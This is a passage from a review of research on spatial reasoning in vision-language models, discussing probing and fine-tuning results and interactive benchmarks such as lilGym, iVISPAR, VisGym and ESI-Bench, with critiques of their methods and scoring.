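They also trained parts of the models separately to find where the improvement came from. Training only the last five layers of the language model gave at most 17% of the gain from training all its layers. Training only the earlier layers gave 96–102% of that gain in three models, and in Qwen it worked better than training all the layers. Training only the image encoder left three of the four models near chance. In models trained throughout, undoing the changes to the encoder altered accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while undoing the changes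 to the earlier language layers returned accuracy to 52–55%.

The encoder had therefore already supplied enough information for most of the gain, and the last layers could turn it into the right word once the earlier ones had put it in a suitable form. What the models learned was still narrow. The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy (in per cent) after training on 1,000 examples from different coordinate systems:

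| Tested on | No training | Trained on all three | Cartesian only | Polar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | 55.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 77.6 |
| Single line | 45.0 | 79.5 | 66.2 | 72.8 |
| Polar | 50.8 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 67.3 |

Training on Cartesian items barely improved accuracy on polar ones. On polar questions about direction, accuracy fell from 51% to 26% because the model answered with Cartesian words. Training on polar items improved accuracy on both types. Cartesian training helped the two LLaVA models more, and they gained 8.5 and 13.1 points on polar items.

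Changing the dots' shape or removing the grid made little difference to most of the trained models, but new colours lowered scores by 11 to 30 points. Swapping the roles of red and blue lowered the scores of three of the four models by 17 to 26 points. Some of what they had learned evidently applied only to red dots that had to move towards blue ones.

After training on a thousand examples of rotation alone, Qwen scored 51% on the direction of rotations. Training on the full mix reduced its average error on the size of a rotation from 22.3 to 10.5 degrees, but always answering 22.5 degrees would produce about the same error. After that training, 44% of its answers were one of three values near the middle of the range.

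### Encoded or used?

Gazak and colleagues conclude that the open models have the spatial ability but fail to use it in their answers. The probes and training experiments support this for shifts and changes of size, since the information reaches the last layer and modest training connects it to the right words. The evidence is much weaker for rotation, because the encoder probes were less accurate and training on rotation didn't help.

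It is also debatable whether an unconnected signal counts as an ability. A probe learns from labelled examples which pattern of activations goes with "left", and the model lacks that link before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had exposed a general skill the models already had, we would expect it to survive a change of colour or coordinate system better than it did. The more cautious reading is that the models contain useful information about position but must still learn how to use it in this task.

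To find out whether a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Wang and Xu did this with a simpler question, which quarter of a photograph an object is in. They calculated the average activations for each quarter and added

α × (average for another quarter − average for the current one)

to the activations at the object's name. They used α = 5, which makes the push five times as large as the natural difference. In nine of ten models, pushing towards a wrong quarter lowered accuracy by 8 to 21 points when the prompt asked for the letter only. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, fell from 74.2% to 53.6%. The stored location can therefore influence the answer, though the size of the push leaves open how much it normally does.

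The prompt "Let's think step by step" had suppressed the immediate effect in most models, but all ten showed it when the prompt asked them to describe where they saw the object. Even an intervention can mislead, since Janus-Pro-7B showed the strongest immediate effect under this second prompt, yet pushing its activations did not change the accuracy of its full replies.

Cui and colleagues removed the horizontal part of the image encoder's position code in three small models. Accuracy on CV-Bench's left-right questions fell to 48–50%, while accuracy on its up-down questions changed by at most 5.6 points. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered 90.1% of the left-right questions correctly before the change. So although it guessed left and right for Sophon's dots, it does use horizontal position when the question names two objects in a photograph.

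One possible reason is that models attach a location to the word for an object, as Kang and colleagues found, but "the red points" refers to dots scattered across the picture, which have no single location. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained models still averaged only 50–62% when Gazak and colleagues varied the number of dots in each set from 1 to 30.

### StateSight: structure that the picture doesn't show directly

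Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, also used generated pictures with exact answers, but tested newer models on tasks that require several steps. There are 300 items of each kind:

- A flat pattern of six labelled squares folds into a cube, and the model has to name the face opposite a highlighted one.
- A drawing shows towers of cubes, and the model has to count all the cubes, including hidden ones.
- A 10 × 10 grid has grey cells, and the model has to count the separate grey regions. Cells that touch only at a corner don't connect.

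Thirty people answered 20 items of each kind without making sketches. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite face | 59.3 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Cubes in towers | 33.3 | 18.7 | 68.8 |
| Grey regions | 28.3 | 7.3 | 64.3 |

On the first task, guessing among the five other faces is right 20% of the time, so GPT-5.5's chance-corrected accuracy is about 0.49, compared with 0.76 for people. Both models always answered in the required format, so formatting doesn't explain the gap.

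The settings probably explain some of it. Lin switched off both models' reasoning, limited the length of their replies and gave GPT-5.5 the pictures in low detail. GPT-5.2 did far better on SpatialTunnel with reasoning than without it, so these scores may be well below what the models can do. The two counting tasks also require an exact total, so a model that misses one cube gets no credit. If a tall tower completely hides a shorter one, the picture doesn't determine the total, which might be one reason people did only moderately well.

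Nineteen of the 60 shared items were nevertheless clearly solvable, since at least 80% of the participants answered each one correctly. Both models missed five of these items, and exactly one model missed each of six others.

Lin also asked the models to explain their answers on 30 items per task. Of the 180 replies, 64 were correct, 72 described the picture wrongly, and 41 described it acceptably but followed a wrong procedure. The remaining three combined errors or contained an invented detail. This suggests that misreading the picture was the most common problem, but the explanations may not match how the models produced their answers. StateSight used no probes or interventions, so it can't show whether the models had encoded the right structure but failed to use it.

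## iVISPAR and lilGym: acting on a scene instead of answering once

In every benchmark described so far, a model receives fixed images or text, gives an answer and stops. This format, static question answering, omits much of what people use spatial reasoning for. Someone rearranging a crowded shelf has to plan, keep track of what has moved and notice when something doesn't fit. In interactive benchmarks, a model acts on a scene and then receives the result. Models have mostly scored low on them, but a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with spatial reasoning.

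### The case against static questions, and a reply

A static question usually has few possible answers, so guessing often works. The scene never changes, and the model never sees the consequences of a mistake. In *iVISPAR*, Mayer, Ballout and colleagues (2025) argue that such benchmarks miss the multi-step nature of real spatial problems. In *ESI-Bench*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) add that even tests with videos or many photographs fix in advance what the model sees, so they can't show whether it would have looked in the right place.

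A model can score points on questions about videos without tracking change, even though such questions should require it. *Spatial-Interactor* (2026) reports that shuffling the 32 frames of each video in VSTI-Bench, a test about movement through rooms, lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 0.8 points. After the model was trained on data that included sequences of actions and views, the same shuffle lowered its score by 7.0 points. Frame order evidently helps in answering some of the questions, but the original model made little use of it.

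The main reply is that static questions can also need many steps. A CLEVR program can have 20 functions, although a model can often skip some of them. SpatialViz, the test on which Grok-4 ran out of tokens, has 1,180 questions that involve mentally rotating, folding or animating objects. According to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page, people answer about 82% of them correctly.

A static question can ask for a whole plan. *SpatiaLQA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a photograph of a room and a task, such as picking up the bottom book in a stack. The model must list the two to ten steps required and state which depend on which. GPT-5, the best of 41 models, scored 76.0 out of 100 for the steps and 47.0 for the dependencies, while one human participant scored 97.6 and 92.5. Between two-step tasks and tasks with eight to ten steps, GPT-4o's score fell from 77.7 to 49.7 for the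 steps and from 54.6 to 6.5 for the dependencies.

A static puzzle is harder than an interactive one in one respect, because the model has to work out the intermediate states without seeing them. *MentisOculi* (2026) includes a sliding puzzle in which the model sees a scrambled picture and must give the full sequence of moves at once. A model that moves one tile at a time sees each new board. But a static test can't measure whether the model uses the result of one action to choose the next.

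### lilGym: making a sentence true

In *lilGym*, an agent (a system that chooses actions) receives an NLVR sentence and a picture of three boxes. It edits the picture until the sentence is true or, in some tasks, false. If the boxes are empty and the sentence calls for a tower with exactly one black block and one yellow block, the agent can put a yellow block in any box, add a black one on top and stop.

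Many other pictures would also make this sentence true, but NLVR's labels cover only its own pictures. The lilGym team therefore paid three programmers to write, for each of 2,661 sentences, a short Python program that checks the sentence against any arrangement of shapes. Training depended on these programs, since agents rewarded only for recreating one of NLVR's own pictures stayed at zero accuracy.

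The tasks come in four versions. As in NLVR, the boxes hold either towers or scattered shapes, but here they start either empty or filled. In the filled versions, the agent has to reverse the sentence's current truth value. The team trained small networks by reinforcement learning, including one based on ViLT, an older VLM that researchers had also tested on VSR. An attempt fails if the agent takes an invalid action or doesn't finish within 12 actions. The best-known results are 76.23% on the easiest version's test tasks and 16.81% on the hardest version's. The next table gives the ViLT agent's accuracy on the development tasks, in per cent:

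| Version | Possible actions | All sentences | Sentences with a spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, empty start | 13 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| Towers, filled start | 13 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Scattered shapes, empty start | 2,661 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Scattered shapes, filled start | 2,661 | 13.3 | 10.1 |

(The number of actions in the scattered versions matches the number of sentences only by coincidence.)

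Spatial language explains little of the difference between the versions. The two tower versions use the same sentences, but accuracy was 28 points lower when the boxes started full. On the tower tasks, the agent did as well on sentences with a spatial relation as on the rest. With scattered shapes, agents often failed because they tried to place a shape on the divider between two boxes, which ends the attempt even if the agent understood the sentence.

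Exploration during training was another obstacle, because an agent learns from success only if it happens to stop at the right moment. When the team forced agents to stop during training as soon as they reached a correct picture, test accuracy on the hardest version rose from 16.81% to about 30%. The tasks are solvable, since one of the researchers completed all 200 sampled tasks, 50 from each version.

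Interactive tasks can have shortcuts too. More pictures make a sentence false than true, and agents generally did better when the goal was to make the sentence false. For example, if a sentence says that a box has exactly four black shapes, removing one is usually enough.

The lilGym team tested on both of NLVR's test sets because the originally private one had become public by then. Newer models may therefore have seen either set in training. Scores for current general-purpose VLMs on lilGym are hard to find.

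### How iVISPAR works

Mayer and colleagues tested general-purpose VLMs without training them for the task. Their benchmark, whose name is short for Interactive Visual-Spatial Reasoning, is a variant of the sliding-tile puzzle with coloured solids instead of numbered tiles. A game runs like this:

1. A program places between 2 and 11 solids on a 4 × 4 board. Each has a different combination of shape (cube, sphere, pyramid or cylinder) and colour (red, green, blue or yellow).
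2. The model receives the current board, the goal arrangement and written instructions.
3. It explains its reasoning and gives one command, such as "move blue sphere right", which moves a solid by one square.
4. The program carries out the command if it can. If the square is occupied or off the board, nothing moves. In either case the model sees the resulting board.
5. The game continues until the board matches the goal or the model has used 20 moves.

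The A* search algorithm finds the shortest solution from any board, so the researchers know how many moves each puzzle needs. They made three puzzles for every combination of 2 to 11 solids and 2 to 11 moves, for a total of 300. Each model played all 300 in three forms: a 3D picture from an angle, a 2D picture from directly above, and a text description. Thirty people played the 3D version by typing the same kind of command.

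These are the shares of puzzles that the models solved, in per cent:

| Model | 3D | 2D | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.7 | 89.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 37.3 | 6.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 1.7 | 9.4 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.7 | 1.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 15.3 |

People played only the 3D version, and they did better than every model on it. The three proprietary models did better with 2D pictures than with text, but the three open models did best with text, even though Mayer and colleagues conclude that VLMs generally do better with 2D pictures.

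Because the puzzles and commands are the same in all three forms, the differences must come from how the board appears. Sonnet solved nearly 90% of the puzzles when it saw the board from above, so it could plan most solutions and phrase the commands. Its 61-point drop in 3D points to trouble reading the angled view. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL solved some puzzles from text but almost none from pictures, so their main weakness was vision.

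The 2D scores may still overstate how well the models judged positions. The pictures included chess-style labels such as "d2", so a model could read the labels and work with coordinates instead of relying on sight alone. In one published reply, the model used the green cylinder's position, d2, and its target, c2, to work out that the cylinder should move left.

The models rarely broke the command format. More often, they tried to move a solid into an occupied square or off the board, or made legal moves that took the board further from the goal. Moves away from the goal were especially frequent in 3D. Adding more solids made the picture versions harder but had little effect on the text version, where the length of the solution mattered more.

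### What a wrong move costs

Suppose a model chooses a move that brings the board closer to the goal 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it solves a five-move puzzle without a mistake is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

For an eleven-move puzzle, the chance of getting every move right is 0.31. If the model had to give the whole solution at once, as in a static test, one wrong move would usually spoil it.

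In iVISPAR the model can recover from mistakes. A legal move in the wrong direction adds one to the distance from the goal, so it uses two moves, the mistake itself and one to make up for it. A five-move puzzle with a 20-move limit allows seven such mistakes (5 + 2 × 7 = 19). The same 90% model would solve more than 99.9% of the five-move puzzles and about 97% of the eleven-move ones.

A model that moved in the right direction only half the time would still solve about 26% of the five-move puzzles and 23% of the full set of 300. In 3D, only Sonnet did better than that. The other models must have moved the wrong way at least as often as the right way, wasted many moves on impossible commands or repeated the same mistakes, so occasional slips can't explain their failures in 3D.

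How far a model can recover from a mistake depends on the task. *PACE* (2026) contrasts the classic sliding puzzle, in which a player can undo every move, with Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A Sokoban player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the game unsolvable. A single error therefore counts much more heavily in a Sokoban success rate.

Mayer and colleagues also wanted to give credit for progress in unsolved games, so they report a "step-deviation from optimal path". They define it as

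R(t) = d(sₜ, s*) − d(s₀, s*),

where s₀ is the starting board, sₜ is the board after t moves, s* is the goal and d is the length of the shortest solution between two boards. They explain that zero means the model is following an optimal path, but the formula as printed doesn't do this. After two perfect moves in a five-move puzzle, it gives 3 − 5 = −2, and at the goal it gives −5. A model that never moves anything scores zero.

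Adding the number of moves made would fix it:

R(t) = t + d(sₜ, s*) − d(s₀, s*).

This is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 after the two perfect moves and rises by two with each legal move in the wrong direction.

The published averages fit neither formula well. In the picture versions, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL solved almost no puzzles and had average deviations between 6.5 and 6.8. A model that made no progress should average about 0 under the printed formula and more than 10 under the corrected one. The puzzles start an average of 6.5 moves from the goal, so the figures look more like the number of moves still needed. If so, these two models ended, on average, no closer to the goal than they started. Sonnet averaged 1.4 in 2D and 4.1 in 3D.

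### Planning, command format and memory

A low iVISPAR score could reflect poor planning instead of poor spatial perception, but Mayer and colleagues limited the need for planning by choosing only puzzles in which no solid has to detour around another. The length of the shortest solution is the sum of each solid's distance to its target, so a model can usually make progress by moving any misplaced solid closer. On crowded boards, the model may still have to move the solids in the right order.

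The command format probably mattered little, even though the instructions contradict themselves by requiring the model to end its reply with the action and also with a list of coordinates. Illegal commands were rare, so most replies evidently contained a usable action.

The effect of memory is harder to judge. The models received only the past two steps, while people could remember the whole game and learn from earlier games. The current board and the goal contain everything needed to choose a good move, but a model with a short history may keep moving a solid back and forth because it no longer has access to its earlier moves. Mayer and colleagues limited the history because the models often mixed up the order of events in longer image sequences.

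### VisGym and newer models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory directly in *VisGym*, using newer models. Their benchmark has 17 interactive tasks, including jigsaws, mazes, sliding blocks, rotating an object to match a target, and moving a simulated robot arm. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 12 models, with a success rate of 46.6% on the easy versions and 26.0% on the hard ones.

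On four of the tasks, they varied how much of the history GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models received. Performance generally improved with up to about four turns of history, then fell with the full history. The best length varied by task and model, but the result suggests that the short history in iVISPAR was not the main reason models scored low on it.

Text feedback made a more consistent difference. In VisGym, a model normally gets a message when a move fails, for example because it hit a wall. When Wang and colleagues removed these messages from four tasks, every model's average fell. In iVISPAR, a model has to work out from the board that nothing has moved, so it may repeat an impossible command because it didn't notice that the first attempt failed. Messages don't always help, since some models in VisGym kept walking into a wall after being told they had hit it.

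VisGym also compared pictures with text. GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times higher with text, which suggests that vision is its main weakness. With text, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one task, got worse on another and changed little on two. On a puzzle about moving matchsticks to correct an equation, all four models did better with the picture, probably because the text version drew the digits with irregularly spaced characters. The gap between text and pictures therefore depends partly on how clear the text is, which may also explain why Sonnet did worse with iVISPAR's text than with its 2D pictures.

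In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models a picture of the finished solution in five tasks. Success rose substantially overall, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on two of the tasks, often because they stopped too early. The researchers traced this failure to a perceptual error by using a static question. They showed Gemini the starting picture and the solution for these two tasks and asked whether they looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes 80% of the time for one task and 57% for the other.

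Results for newer models on sliding puzzles are sparse. Wizwand's *Sliding Puzzle* (2026) leaderboard lists solve rates from May 2026 of 22.2% for GPT-5.5, 11.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56.3% for a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The puzzle is probably the classic one that *PACE* describes, with numbered tiles and a single empty square. Tiles constantly block each other in that version, so it needs much more planning than iVISPAR, and its scores are not comparable with iVISPAR's. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini rates would fit two and one successes out of nine, so the sample may have been very small.

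### Choosing where to look

A model can act to gather information as well as to change the scene. ESI-Bench has 3,081 tasks in simulated rooms, where an agent can walk around, turn its view and handle objects for up to 30 steps before it answers. The agent might have to find out what a container can hold, or whether two objects that look close together are actually close.

Hong and colleagues compared how the model did when it received a single view, received 30 views from a random path, chose its own actions, or received views from a prepared path that reveals the answer. If the model fails when it chooses its own actions but succeeds with the prepared views, the problem lies in its choice of actions, not in its ability to interpret what it sees.

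This pattern held on most tasks with models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1. The models did much better when they could explore than when they received fixed views, and 30 random views often made their answers worse. But most of the remaining failures came from poor choices of action, which led to uninformative views and then to more poor choices. On some tasks, even the prepared views didn't help enough. People tended to look for a view that might prove them wrong, while the models settled on an answer early and with high confidence.

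This is good evidence that a static test can miss a weakness, because a model may interpret well-chosen views correctly without being able to find them. It is weaker evidence of how often the weakness matters, because Hong and colleagues deliberately chose questions that a passive observer can't answer, so an advantage for exploration is partly built into the benchmark.

*Spatial-Interactor* provides limited evidence that acting on a scene uses some of the same skills as answering static questions. Its training set includes ordinary spatial questions and questions about recorded actions, such as how the camera moved between two views. Qwen2.5-VL-7B never acted during this training but still improved on two interactive tests. Its success rate rose from 7% to 14% on the 100 tasks in WalkerBench, which involves navigation and measurement, and from 32.9% to 41.2% on 240 ESI-Bench tasks.

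The same training raised the model's average by 8.4 points on four static benchmarks absent from the training data, about the same as its gain on the interactive tests. On four other static benchmarks the average rose by 25.0 points, but some of the training questions came from the same families as those benchmarks, so the larger gain may not mean that little of the improvement carried over to acting. There are so few interactive tasks that each of those success rates has a margin of error of roughly five to seven points, which leaves the size of the improvement on them uncertain. Even after training, the model failed 86% of the WalkerBench tasks and solved none that involved distance.
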